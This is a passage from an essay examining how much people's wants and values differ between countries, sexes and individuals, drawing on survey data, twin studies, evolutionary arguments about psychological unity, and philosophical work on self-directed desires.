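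Even when guesses about which country people come from are nearly always right, people often have more in common with a random foreigner than with a random compatriot. In the example with a hundred uncorrelated traits, if all traits count equally, a person from the first country is more similar to a random person from the second than to a random compatriot about 35% of the time. Guesses can still be 97% correct because the guesser compares a person with two national averages, in which individual peculiarities have cancelled out. A comparison between two people includes the peculiarities of both.

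Edwards's argument therefore shows that national patterns can be recognisable even when the between-group share of variation is small, but it doesn't refute Lewontin's 85%. The 35% is more relevant to how well one person's wishes represent another's, and the 97% to whether the two countries have distinct profiles.

### Which answers differ most

In *Cross-cultural differences in a global "Survey of World Views"*, Saucier, Kenner and colleagues compared 33 countries on nearly 50 psychological variables to find where they differed most, using answers from 8,883 people, mostly students. Countries differed most in religion, habitual behaviour, family roles and living arrangements, and ethnonationalism. They differed less in values and the other topics that cross-cultural psychologists usually study. They differed moderately in materialism and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others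 for one's own ends).

Materialism and Machiavellianism are the most self-centred of these variables. Religious belief and views about how families should live are largely impersonal, while ethnonationalism is a form of partiality. The finding about ethnonationalism does not necessarily contradict Romano and colleagues, who found that nations hardly differ in how much their members favour compatriots in a money game. Ethnonationalism is about a people defined by descent rather than citizenship, and people may also differ more in what they say about their nation than in how they treat a stranger from it.

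The World Values Survey shows a similar contrast. Of the variables that Hanel and colleagues compared, countries differed most in what people think can be morally justified. A Pakistani who thinks divorce is never justifiable and a Swede who thinks it always is disagree about the same thing, because neither statement refers to its speaker. The survey also includes a question about how important family is in the respondent's life. If 98% of people in each of two countries say it is important, the cultural FST for that question is zero, but they agree only in form, because each respondent means their own family.

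Country also predicts answers to the World Values Survey better than education, income, age or sex does. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, used 160 questions that people in all 59 countries in their sample had answered. They formed groups of people who shared a country and two other characteristics, such as men aged 25 to 44 in Kenya, and compared pairs of groups that differed in only one respect. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if two groups answer in the same proportions and 1 if they have no answers in common. It averaged 0.478 when the groups came from different countries, 0.288 when they differed in education, 0.281 for income, 0.272 for age and 0.214 for sex. About 92% of the time, a random pair of groups from different countries diverged more than a random pair that differed in sex. The figure was about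 82% when the comparison was with a pair that differed in education.

All five averages are probably too high, because some groups contained as few as 11 people. If half of a population says yes to a question, the percentages in two random groups of 11 will differ by about 17 points on average by chance. This makes the exact figures hard to interpret, but it is unlikely to explain why the average for country is so much higher than the others, since the groups in the other comparisons could be just as small. The result still doesn't mean that most variation lies between countries, because it only compares country with four other characteristics, and people who share all five may have very different values.

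The finding is also weak evidence about what people want for themselves, because only 11 of the 160 questions are about happiness and wellbeing. Another 35 are about politics, 31 about trust, social ties and membership of organisations, 12 about ethics and 4 about religion. The largest category, with 42 questions, covers social values, norms and stereotypes, and includes some indexical items such as how important friends are in the respondent's life. Jian and colleagues averaged the divergence over questions, so the larger categories count for more. Their finding is good evidence that where people live is associated with their opinions about public life, but this could be true even if people everywhere wanted much the same comforts.

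### Work and personality

For questions about people's own working lives, the share of variation between countries is closer to that in the earlier surveys. *Differences in work values* (2014) analysed individual answers about the kinds of values that Hofstede first studied among IBM employees, and found that about 85% of the variation was within countries. Many of Hofstede's questions are about what people want from their own jobs, such as free time or security. Others are about how bosses should behave.

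*Differences in work values* points out that measurement error inflates the 85% of variation found within countries. If the answers have a reliability of 0.6, the between-country share rises from 15% to 23%. The study also splits the variation within countries by region and socioeconomic position, and recommends that employers consider these as well as nationality. It cites earlier research by Gerhart and Fang that found more variation in values between organisations than between countries. A multinational company may therefore learn more about what its staff care about from who joins each firm than from where the firm is located.

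National differences in personality are smaller still. McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *The economics of global personality diversity*, analysed 760,242 people in 135 countries who completed a 300-item questionnaire measuring 30 aspects of personality. Differences between countries accounted for a median of 3.3% of the variation in an aspect, which corresponds to an average overlap of 92% between two countries. The share ranged from about 1% for gregariousness to about 18% for cheerfulness, and reached roughly 10% for only four aspects.

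One of those four is achievement-striving, which is closer to a self-centred preference than most of the others. In the earlier value surveys, too, national averages differed more in how much people valued pleasure and power than in how much they valued caring for others. So some self-centred wants vary noticeably from country to country, as moral and religious views do, though they vary less than views about sex and faith.

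Well over half of the participants in the personality sample were American, and people who volunteer for a 300-item test may be more alike across countries than the general populations are. That would make the between-country shares too small. McCarthy and colleagues nonetheless found that some populations are more diverse in personality than others, which a between-country share doesn't measure.

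Muthukrishna and colleagues found a similar pattern in the World Values Survey, where answers vary more within countries that are culturally closer to the United States. The correlation between cultural distance from the United States and one measure of internal variation was −0.75. Part of this correlation may be arithmetical, because a country where nearly everyone gives the same answer has little variation and is also likely to be far from a country whose population is divided.

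### Are nations the right groups?

In 2016, Taras, Steel and Kirkman reviewed 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in values was within countries. They argued that nations may therefore be the wrong units for studying culture, and suggested that it might make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions, social classes, and free or oppressed societies.

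In 2012, Minkov and Hofstede had defended nations as units for comparing cultures. They grouped 299 regions in 28 countries by their average answers to World Values Survey questions, without using national borders. The regions overwhelmingly fell into groups with others from the same country, even where neighbouring countries were culturally similar. Akaliyski, Welzel, Bond and Minkov (2021) added that culture is by definition collective, so it should not be judged by variation among individuals. When they averaged individuals' answers by town or region, nations accounted for most of the variation in values.

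These results are compatible, because averaging removes most of the individual variation. In the earlier example of a trait with a total variance of 100, 10 was between countries and 90 within them. Suppose that 5 of the 90 is between towns and 85 is between people in the same town. If researchers average the answers of 50 people in each town, the individual variation contributes only 85/50, or 1.7, to the variance of the town averages. The share between countries is then

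10 / (10 + 5 + 1.7) = 60%

Among the same people, nationality explains 10% of the differences between individuals and 60% of the differences between town averages, so each side of the dispute can quote a correct figure. The 60% figure shows something the 10% figure doesn't, which is that towns in one country resemble one another more than they would if only local circumstances mattered. But it doesn't make any townsperson's values easier to predict.

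Some countries also have large regional differences. Muthukrishna and colleagues found an average cultural FST of 0.11 between regions of India and 0.05 between regions of China, but only 0.01 between regions of the United States. Regions with 100 respondents each would differ by 0.005 to 0.01 by chance alone, so the American figure could be mostly noise. Regions of the European Union, which lie in different countries, averaged 0.09. Indian regions differ from one another slightly more than India as a whole differs from the United States. A national sample hides these differences because it averages people with opposing views. A national average is therefore a poor substitute for regional data in India, though it loses little in the United States.

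Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017) compared the values of ethnic groups within 76 countries. They found that ethnicity predicts people's values, but that values vary far more within groups than between them. Countries with many ethnic groups were therefore not especially diverse in values.

Small differences between groups can have large consequences when people make decisions collectively. Suppose two countries differ by a d of 0.38 in how strongly people favour a law, and that the neutral point is halfway between their averages. About 57% of people in one country will support the law and 57% in the other will oppose it, although the two distributions of views overlap by 85%. If each country decides by majority vote, one will adopt the law and the other won't. Similarly, Desmet and colleagues found that within countries, civil conflict was worse and public goods were scarcer where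 ethnic and cultural divisions coincided more closely, even though ethnicity accounted for little of the variation in values.

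## Shared biology, sex differences and twins

Some evolutionary psychologists argue that belonging to one species by itself limits how differently human minds can work. If they are right, surveys record variations on a single human psychology. Sex differences and twin studies help to test this idea because both allow comparisons between people in the same society.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the argument in a blog post, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). It concerns complex adaptations, useful features such as the eye or the capacity for fear that depend on many genes working together. Suppose gene B helps only people who also have gene A. While A is rare, B rarely helps anyone, so natural selection hardly favours it. Once nearly everyone has A, B can spread, followed by a gene C that depends on both. A complex adaptation therefore evolves one gene at a time, with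 each new gene depending on genes that almost the whole species already shares.

Sexual reproduction keeps breaking up combinations of genes, which prevents a minority from evolving a complex adaptation of its own. In Yudkowsky's example, an adaptation needs six genes, and 10% of people carry each one independently of the others. Only one person in a million (0.1⁶) then has all six, and that person passes on about half of them to each child. Complex adaptations must therefore be nearly universal, and people can differ only in simpler ways, just as two birds both have wings but one may have slightly smoother feathers. A single mutation can also disable a mechanism in some people.

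Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, had already made the academic version of this argument. They conclude that genetic differences between people mostly affect quantities within a shared design. They still expect people to behave differently, because the same mechanism can produce different results in different circumstances. Diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, for example, but the design she shares with other ants limits what she can become. Tooby and Cosmides think that most heritable differences in personality are either genetic noise or a side effect of selection by parasites, which favours people with unusual biochemistry.

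The argument gives much more support to the claim that people have the same kinds of desires than to the claim that they want the same outcomes. Yudkowsky gives sexual jealousy as one example of a universal trait. If everyone has the capacity for it, everyone wants their own partner to be faithful. But when two men love the same woman, this shared psychology makes them rivals.

### Objections to the argument

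Gene A doesn't have to be nearly universal before B can spread. If 20% of people have A, B's average advantage is a fifth of what it would be if everyone had A. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that this may be enough, provided that B does no harm in people without A. Other commenters mentioned frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant does well while rare but badly once common. Cheats, for instance, may prosper among trusting people but not among other cheats. Such selection can preserve several personality types indefinitely.

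Sexual reproduction would still break up a type that depended on many scattered genes, but genes are sometimes inherited together. Ruffs, a species of wading bird, have three inherited types of male with different plumage and courtship behaviour. The difference depends on a stretch of chromosome containing about a hundred genes, which birds inherit as a block. Nobody has found anything comparable for human motives, but the ruff shows that Yudkowsky's rule has exceptions besides sex.

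*The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (Sotala, 2010) presents a different objection, from Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's book *The 10,000 Year Explosion*. They accept that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving Africa. But they argue that simple changes can spread quickly and have large effects, so different populations probably have slightly different minds. Apparently nobody in central and northern Europe had the gene for digesting milk in adulthood 7,000 to 8,000 years ago, and about 80% of people there now have it. Dog breeds, many of them only a few centuries old, differ a great deal in temperament and learning. A Border collie learns a new command after about five repetitions, while a basset hound needs 80 to 100.

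The examples of milk digestion and dog breeds don't show that selection has changed what any human population wants, because digesting milk depends on a simple genetic switch and dog breeders deliberately select for behaviour. Dogs also fit the idea of a common design fairly well, since breeds differ mostly in how readily they do things that all dogs can do. Cochran and Harpending also list recently spread gene variants that affect brain development and neurotransmitters, but the spread of a variant doesn't show how it affects people's motives.

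Even among people who share a common biological design, a small psychological difference can matter greatly if it decides whether their wants are compatible. Wanting a comfortable house is psychologically close to wanting the best house in town. Economic growth can give everyone in a town a comfortable house, but only one household can ever have the best. Rivalry is milder when people compete in different fields, so that one is the best pianist in town and another the best gardener.

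### Men and women

Yudkowsky allows sex as the one exception to psychological unity. When two designs compete within a species, the better one usually replaces the other before either becomes complex. But neither sex can replace the other, so selection can build separate male and female adaptations. It does so only where it pushes the sexes in opposite directions. Otherwise, changes that benefit one sex carry over to the other, which is why men have nipples. If this is right, men and women should differ most in desires related to mating and much less in other desires.

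Sex differences in values are small. *Sex differences in value priorities* (Schwartz and Rubel, 2005) compared men and women on Schwartz's ten values, using 127 samples from 70 countries with 77,528 participants. Men consistently gave more importance to power, achievement, pleasure, stimulation and self-direction, while women gave more to benevolence and universalism. The median difference was 0.15 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and the largest, for power, was 0.32. In a population that is half male and half female, sex would therefore explain about 0.6% of the variance in a typical value and 2.5% of the variance in power.

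Falk and Hermle (2018) found similarly small differences in the Global Preference Survey. The table's figure for "partner's looks" comes from Lippa's (2007) analysis of a BBC internet survey, in which about 218,000 people chose the three traits they valued most in a partner. The figure for casual sex comes from Hyde (2005), who collected the results of 46 meta-analyses of sex differences.

| Want or attitude | Higher average | d | Overlap |
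|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | Men | 0.05 | 98% |
| Altruism | Women | 0.11 | 96% |
| Willingness to retaliate | Men | 0.13 | 95% |
| Risk-taking | Men | 0.17 | 93% |
| Power | Men | 0.32 | 87% |
| Importance of a partner's looks | Men | 0.55 | 78% |
| Approval of casual sex | Men | 0.81 | 69% |

The differences are largest for sex and partners, as the argument predicts, but they aren't fixed. Petersen and Hyde (2010) later put the difference in attitudes to casual sex at a d of 0.45, which raises the overlap to 82%.

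The size of the differences also varies between countries. Falk and Hermle combined the six economic preferences and found that men and women differed more in richer countries (a correlation of 0.67 with income per head) and in countries with more gender equality (0.56). *Cross-national variation in the size of sex differences in values* reports a similar pattern for several of Schwartz's values, using representative samples from 25 countries and students from 68. Its proposed explanation is that women inherently care more about benevolence and universalism, and men more about power, achievement and stimulation, so both sexes follow these inclinations once they are freer to.

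Comparisons between countries can't establish this explanation. Connolly, Goossen and Hjerm (2020) followed European countries over time and found no evidence that rising gender equality increased the differences in values. Random error in the answers may also contribute, because it shrinks d more where answers are less reliable. If answers have a reliability of 0.35 in poor countries and 0.65 in rich ones, the same real difference will look about 36% larger in the rich ones.

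### What people want in a partner

In the best-known study of mate preferences, Buss (1989) questioned 10,047 people in 37 samples from 33 countries. In every sample, women gave more weight than men to a partner's financial prospects, and men gave more weight than women to good looks. Walter and colleagues (2020) found the same differences among 14,399 people in 45 countries. Most sex differences in values and economic preferences are less consistent across countries than these.

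Men and women nevertheless agree about much of what makes a good partner, and both ranked kindness and intelligence near the top in Buss's data. When Buss and colleagues (1990) analysed 31 characteristics, sex explained an average of only 2.4% of the variation in how much people cared about each one, while culture explained 14%. That 2.4% corresponds to a d of 0.31, about twice the median for Schwartz's values, but the distributions for men and women still overlap by 88%. Culture mattered most for chastity, which both sexes considered very important in China and hardly cared about in Sweden.

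Buss also found that men wanted a wife 2.7 years younger than themselves on average, and women wanted a husband 3.4 years older. These preferences differ, but the same marriage can satisfy both. Two men of the same age who share a preference for a younger wife may compete for the same woman. So some of the clearest psychological differences between men and women help them agree on an outcome, while similarities among men, or among women, can lead to conflict.

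The findings don't settle why the sexes differ. Evolutionary psychologists point out that pregnancy makes having children more demanding for women, so ancestral women gained more from a partner with resources. Eagly and Wood (1999) argued instead that the preferences follow from the division of labour, since a woman who can't earn much has good reason to want a husband who can. They reanalysed Buss's data and found that some of the differences were smaller in more gender-equal countries. Walter and colleagues found that couples were closer in age in such countries, but gender equality did not reliably predict the other sex differences. The consistency across 45 countries is evidence for some shared cause, but that cause need not be biological, because men have also had more economic power than women in most societies.

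### Are the sexes similar or different overall?

In the same 2005 review, Hyde proposed that men and women are alike on most psychological traits. Of the 124 differences she collected, 30% had a d of 0.10 or less and another 48% were below about 0.35. Del Giudice, Booth and Irwing (2012) replied that comparing one trait at a time misses differences in whole personalities. As with countries, small differences between the sexes can add up over many traits.

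Del Giudice and colleagues analysed 15 personality scales completed by 10,261 Americans. They combined the scales into one distance, D, which accounts for the correlations between traits and can be read like a d for the whole set of scales.

| Analysis | D | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Scores as measured | 1.49 | 46% |
| Corrected for measurement error | 2.71 | 18% |
| Corrected, without the scale for sensitivity | 1.71 | 39% |

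The second overlap was reported as 10% because it was calculated with Cohen's method. A good deal of the distance, D, comes from one scale, which measures whether people are sentimental or tough-minded. Hyde objected that D is hard to interpret because it measures the distance between the sexes along whatever combination of traits separates them best. D also never gets smaller when researchers add a trait, so a questionnaire that measures enough traits can make almost any two groups look far apart.

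For mate preferences, Conroy-Beam and colleagues (2015) found a D of 2.41 between men and women in data from 10,153 people in 37 cultures, which leaves an overlap of 23%. They could correctly identify a person's sex from these preferences alone 92% of the time. The distance was smaller in cultures with more gender equality, the opposite of what Falk and Hermle found for economic preferences, so sex differences don't all seem to vary with equality in the same way.

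Whether D or the separate values of d are more informative depends on the use. D makes sense for mate preferences because someone choosing a partner considers the whole person. It matters less for predicting whether a particular woman is more generous than a particular man. Small differences also do not always combine into a large one. If Schwartz's ten values were uncorrelated and men and women differed by the median d of 0.15 on each, D would be only 0.47 and the overlap would be 81%.

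### What twin studies measure

Most variation in values is among people of the same sex in the same country. To find out where it comes from, geneticists compare identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike in their values, genes are probably the reason.

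The standard method divides the variance in a trait into a genetic part (A), a part due to whatever makes children in the same family alike (C), and a part unique to each person (E), which includes random error. The three parts add up to 1. The correlation between identical twins is A + C, and the correlation between fraternal twins is A/2 + C. It follows that

A = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

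C = 2 × fraternal correlation − identical correlation

E = 1 − identical correlation

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.40 in their wish for adventure and fraternal twins at 0.25. Then A is 0.30, C is 0.10 and E is 0.60. A is the heritability of the trait, which means that 30% of the differences between people in this population are associated with genetic differences. It does not mean that genes cause 30% of any one person's wish for adventure.

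The method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If parents or friends treat identical twins more alike, and this shapes what the twins want, the heritability estimate is too high. Resemblance between spouses makes it too low. When adventurous people marry each other, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants, and the method counts some of the genetic resemblance as family influence.

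### Genes, families and what people want

Psychological traits, including values, are generally heritable. Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined fifty years of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and over 14 million pairs (many of whom took part in several studies), and found an average heritability of 49%. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020) reviewed twin studies of values and concluded that genes contribute substantially, while growing up in the same family generally contributes little or nothing.

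Cesarini and colleagues (2009) had Swedish twins make decisions about real money, including how much to give to charity and which gambles to accept. Genes explained about 20% of the variation in both giving and risk-taking, and shared family environment explained less. These estimates probably understate the influence of genes on people's lasting preferences, because a single decision contains a lot of random error. If the Swedish decisions were as unreliable as those in the repeated experiments in Bonn, genes would account for about 57% of the stable differences in risk-taking and 47% of those in giving.

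Families have more influence on some beliefs, especially while children live at home. Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked adult male twins in the United States how religious they were and how religious they had been growing up. For childhood religiousness, genes explained 12% of the variation and shared family environment 56%. For adult religiousness, the figures were 44% and 18%. The twins may have misremembered their childhoods, and brothers may have done so in the same way. The results suggest that parents have more influence on whether a teenager goes to church than on whether he still goes at 33.

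A heritability of 40% would leave much disagreement within families. If shared environment has no effect, fraternal twins or ordinary siblings would correlate at 0.20 and identical twins at 0.40. The expected difference between two people is proportional to the square root of 1 minus their correlation, so siblings would differ by only about 11% less than strangers from the same population, and identical twins by about 23% less. Part of the remaining difference is measurement error, but sharing a home and genes does not give people the same priorities.

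### Why heritability can't explain national differences

High heritability within each of two countries does not show whether genes cause the difference between them. In an example from the biologist Richard Lewontin, a farmer sows two handfuls of seed from the same mixed bag, one in rich soil and the other in poor soil. The plants within each field share the same soil, so their differences in height come entirely from genes, but the difference in average height between the two fields comes entirely from the soil.

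The same thing can happen with patience. Suppose two countries have the same mix of genes, and patience is 40% heritable in each. Suppose also that years of high inflation make everyone in one country less patient by 0.45 standard deviations, the average gap in the Global Preference Survey. A twin study in either country will still find a heritability of 40%, because all the twins in each study have lived through the same economic history. But genes contribute nothing to the difference between the countries. A low heritability wouldn't explain the difference either, since two populations could each be genetically uniform and still differ genetically from each other.

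The division of Germany was close to a natural version of this experiment. East and West Germans had lived in one country until after the Second World War, but Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that years after reunification, East Germans were considerably more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for people. Communist rule explains this difference much better than genes do. These are political preferences, but institutions could affect patience or trust in the same way.

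Heritability can also be low for traits that depend completely on genes. Human genes specify two legs, but most people with fewer than two lost a leg through accident or illness, so the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero. If all humans inherited the same capacity for jealousy, its heritability would be zero too. Twin studies therefore show where the differences between people come from, not whether people share a basic psychology.

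Heritability also doesn't show how genes affect a want. A gene might influence it directly through the brain, or it might make someone tall, which changes how other people treat them and what they come to expect from life. Both effects count toward heritability. The estimate also depends on the society. If every child received the same schooling, schooling would no longer contribute to differences between people, and heritability would rise even though no genes had changed.

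### A common design with different settings

The evidence fits the idea that people share a set of basic motives and differ in how strong each one is. Risk-taking, patience and generosity vary by degrees, and even the sexes overlap a great deal on most wants. Genetic research is also consistent with this idea. Most heritable psychological traits depend on very many variants with tiny effects, and these variants work independently, so sexual reproduction can shuffle them without destroying anything. Many small independent effects also add up to a bell curve, which is how geneticists explain why so many traits are distributed in roughly that shape.

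But the fit is only weak evidence that the shared design is innate. People everywhere get hungry and tired, depend on others, and raise children who need years of care. If their minds were flexible and they learned most of their wants from experience, they would probably still learn many of the same ones in every country. Innate design and learning can therefore both easily explain why nearly everyone wants food or comfort. The mate preferences are better evidence, but social roles could also explain them.

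The argument also applies only to traits that evolved biologically. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the comments under his post that it doesn't hold for ideas, because people can change many parts of an idea at once. Shared biology is therefore no reason to expect moral and religious views to be alike, and countries differ more in these views than in most of what people want for themselves.

Differences in the strength of a shared trait can matter as much as differences in mental design. Bruhin and colleagues' moderate and strong altruists may have the same capacity for sympathy, but they would run a charity or a family very differently. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argued that people may be nearly identical compared with all possible minds and still vary enormously by human standards. Those human standards are the relevant ones when people argue about how to divide a budget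 or whom to marry.

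## When each person wants his own good, is that a shared value?

If people share one basic psychology, nearly all of them want their own comfort, their own partner's fidelity and food for their own children. Whether this amounts to a shared value depends on what Anna and Ben have in common when each wants "that I get the loaf". Philosophers developed their answers mainly for beliefs and then extended them to desires.

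In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. When he realised that he was the shopper, he stopped to fix the sack. Perry argues that no belief without an "I" in it explains why he stopped. If he had forgotten that he was John Perry, he could have believed that John Perry was making a mess and still walked on. So replacing "I" with the speaker's name shows who is opposed to whom, but it leaves out the belief that moves each person to act.

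### Wanting to have a property

David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, turned cases like Perry's into a general theory. (*De se* is Latin for "about oneself".) He treats a proposition, such as that nobody starves, as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and a property as the set of possible individuals that have it. On his account, to want something is to want to have a property, such as being healthy or getting the loaf. Impersonal wants are a special case, since someone who wants nobody to starve wants to have the property of living in a world where nobody starves.

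This gives an exact test: a want is impersonal if, in any given world, either everyone has the wanted property or no one does. Living in a world where nobody starves meets this test, but getting the last loaf doesn't, because one person can get it while others go without. Lewis compares a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, to a snob who would like to live in a better part of town. Both want a good location, but the crusader would share his with everyone else in his world.

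By this account Anna and Ben want the same thing, namely to have the property of getting the loaf. That may sound like a play on words, but Lewis has an argument for it. A madman called Heimson believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Hume believed that he was Hume, too, and Heimson's head could match Hume's in every way that bears on what he believes. Since we attribute beliefs to people in order to explain what goes on in their heads and what they do, Lewis concludes that the two men believe the same thing, although Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. Likewise, Anna and Ben both reach for the loaf for the same reason, although only one of them will get it. (A machine that copied Anna's want with the "I" intact would want the loaf for itself.)

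Lewis also imagines two gods who know every fact about their world and want it to be exactly as it is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and neither much cares. If one of them began to care, he would want something more than he does now, but he wouldn't want the world to be any different. Suppose both came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain. They would still rank all possible worlds in the same order, yet one of them would be disappointed. So in unusual cases even people who are alike in outcome can't all get what they want. (Philosophers who think that swapping the gods would produce a different world describe the case differently.)

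Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects that many of our desires rank outcomes in which we don't exist. A man might wish he had never been born, because his family would have been happier. His wish can't be a desire to have a property in that world, since he isn't in it. If Nolan is right, Lewis's theory works well for self-centred wants but can't cover all impersonal ones.

### One loaf, one function

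Let x be the fraction of the loaf that Anna gets, so that Ben gets 1 − x. If both are selfish, a single function describes what they want, provided that it takes the person's position as an input:

my share (Anna, x) = x

my share (Ben, x) = 1 − x

If we leave out each person's position and ask only how Anna and Ben rank the possible states of the world, we get two functions, x for Anna and 1 − x for Ben. Whatever Anna gains, Ben loses, so the correlation between their values across all possible splits is −1. Although both want a larger share for themselves, they rank the splits in exactly opposite order.

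A little generosity doesn't change this. Suppose both give weight w to their own share and 1 − w to the other's. Then Anna's utility is

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x

and Ben's is w − (2w − 1)x. At a w of 0.6, they care only a fifth as much about the split as two egoists would, but they still rank every pair of splits in opposite orders. At 0.5 neither minds who gets the loaf. Below 0.5 each insists that the other should have it, and they are opposed again.

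The result changes if each extra slice matters less than the one before. Suppose welfare rises with the logarithm of a person's share. Anna's favourite split then gives her a fraction w of the loaf, and Ben's gives her 1 − w. If w is 0.6, Anna wants 60% for herself and Ben wants her to have 40%. Both would rather she got 60% than 70%, and 40% than 30%, so they disagree only over the middle fifth of the loaf. If w is 0.5, they want the same outcome. People whose values are alike in form can therefore also want similar outcomes, if the form includes enough concern for others and nobody needs the whole loaf.

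### Wanting to win and thinking that everyone should

Someone who wants his own good need not accept the principle that everyone should pursue their own. The philosopher Brian Medlin argued in 1957 that this egoist principle is incoherent. *Noncognitivism and agent-centered norms* (Ayars and Rosen, 2021) discusses a version of his argument in which Tom and Harry run a race that each would benefit from winning. An egoist watching them must say both that Tom should win and that Harry should win. If saying that someone should win means preferring that he win, she prefers Tom's winning to Harry's and also Harry's winning to Tom's.

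James Dreier answered in 1996 by following Lewis and treating preferences as preferences for properties. The egoist prefers the property of winning to the property of losing. She recognises that Tom can win only by beating Harry, and Harry only by beating Tom, but she needn't have a preference about which of them wins, so the contradiction disappears. In this sense, all egoists share the same preference. Ayars and Rosen compare this to the way Snow White and the Wicked Queen share a belief when each thinks that she herself is the fairest in the land.

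Ayars and Rosen distinguish the egoist from two other people who want their own good just as much. An egomaniac thinks everyone should do what is best for him. A "solitary shark" pursues his own good and has no opinion about what anyone else should do. Ayars and Rosen argue that Dreier's account can't distinguish all such views. For example, an egomaniac called Alan who has lost his memory still thinks everyone should serve him, whoever he is. This isn't a preference for Alan's happiness, because he doesn't know that he is Alan. It also isn't just a preference for being happy himself, because on Dreier's account that would make him an egoist.

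Survey answers don't distinguish these people either. An egoist, an egomaniac and a shark would all tick "Very much like me" beside a description of someone who wants to be rich. If everyone in a country were a shark, they would give uniform answers but share no principle about how people should live.

### Values as what we would want to want

In his contribution to the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), reprinted as Lewis (1999), Lewis says that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to be wanting to want it. An addict who wants a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. The ideal condition is full imaginative acquaintance, which means imagining as vividly and completely as possible what it would be like to have the thing.

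The definition excludes some self-centred wants. If Anna wants the last loaf but would rather not be the kind of person who grabs it, she doesn't value getting it. The gap between wanting and valuing may be one reason people rate benevolence highly in questionnaires but keep most of the money in dictator games. In Schwartz's original survey, respondents answer questions about guiding principles, which are closer to what people want to want.

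Many self-centred wants would survive, since few people wish they didn't want to be free of pain. Whether these wants count as shared values depends on what sort of thing a value can be, a question Lewis says his definition raises. If values can be properties, being free of pain is a single value that everyone can hold. If they can only be states of the world, Anna values Anna being free of pain and Ben values Ben being free of pain, which are two different values.

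Another of the five questions is who "we" are. If "we" means all of humanity and everyone has to agree, one dissenter can stop something from being a value. Suppose 95% of people would value adventure after imagining it fully. Everyone in a random group of twenty would value it only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and a whole country would certainly include exceptions. If "we" means people like the speaker, there will be more values, but fewer people will share each one. Lewis admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different.

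Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, addresses the problem that people may not converge on the same values. Suppose Anna would value adventure under ideal conditions and Ben wouldn't. If "adventure is a value" means that people like the speaker would value it, Anna's claim and Ben's denial are both true, and they are talking past each other. Egan instead uses Lewis's account of beliefs about oneself to argue that believing adventure is a value means ascribing to oneself a disposition to value it. Anna and Ben then disagree because she accepts the same claim he rejects, even though each is right about themselves.

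On Egan's relativism, people can mean the same thing by "value" without sharing any particular value. In earlier work, he argued that disputes about taste make sense only while both sides assume they are alike in the relevant way. Likewise, if Anna learns that nothing would ever make Ben value adventure, she has no reason to keep arguing with him about whether adventure is a value.

### Convergence and optional aims

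Michael Smith accepts much less variation. In the 1989 symposium, Smith argued that someone who judges an action desirable must either have some motive to do it or be irrational. He went further in *The Moral Problem* (1994), where a person has a reason to do something only if all fully rational people would want it done in that person's circumstances. If their desires would not converge, there are no such reasons at all. (The programmer and writer Wei Dai has asked whether selfish values would survive reflection in the first place.)

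This leaves more room for self-centred wants than it seems to, because a person's circumstances include their tastes. In one of Smith's examples, one person prefers wine and another prefers beer. Fully rational people can agree that the first has a reason to go to a wine bar and the second to a pub. Similarly, they might all agree that a hungry person has a reason to look for food for himself. Anna could accept that Ben has this reason without wanting him to find the last loaf before she does. Smith's theory therefore requires people to converge on what anyone should do in a given position, but not on who should get what.

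Thomas Nagel argues in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that many of a person's aims give other people no reason to want them achieved. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* (Kirwin, 2023) quotes him as saying that most of the things we pursue are optional and acquire value "only because of the interest we develop in them". Someone who badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro has a reason to climb it, but his desire gives nobody else a reason to want him to reach the top. Nagel thinks pain is different, because everyone has some reason to want it to stop, whoever is in pain. On this view, Anna has some reason to want Ben's hunger relieved, but none to care about his ambition to be the richest man in town.

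Kirwin defends the opposite view, that even the value of optional things lies in the things themselves. She thinks people differ because each of us is good at recognising some kinds of value and bad at recognising others. One person grew up with classical music and can hear what is good in it, while another can hear what is good in the blues. When she came to like Rothko's paintings, it seemed to her that she had discovered something in them, not just changed her preferences. On her account, two people with different tastes may each be right about different things, so their survey answers can differ even if they don't disagree about what is valuable.

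Her account suits differences in taste better than conflicts of interest. Anna and Ben may be equally good judges of bread and still want different outcomes, because each wants his or her own good. Neither would change sides after learning more about bread.

### Is there a special reason to care about oneself?

Suppose ten people take part in a drug trial, and one, chosen at random, gets the real drug. The researchers then discover that it will probably paralyse whoever took it. Each participant would feel sorry for the unlucky person, but would feel something quite different on learning "it was me". Guillot and O'Brien (2023) use this case in *Self Matters* to argue that I have a special reason to care about something when it will happen to me.

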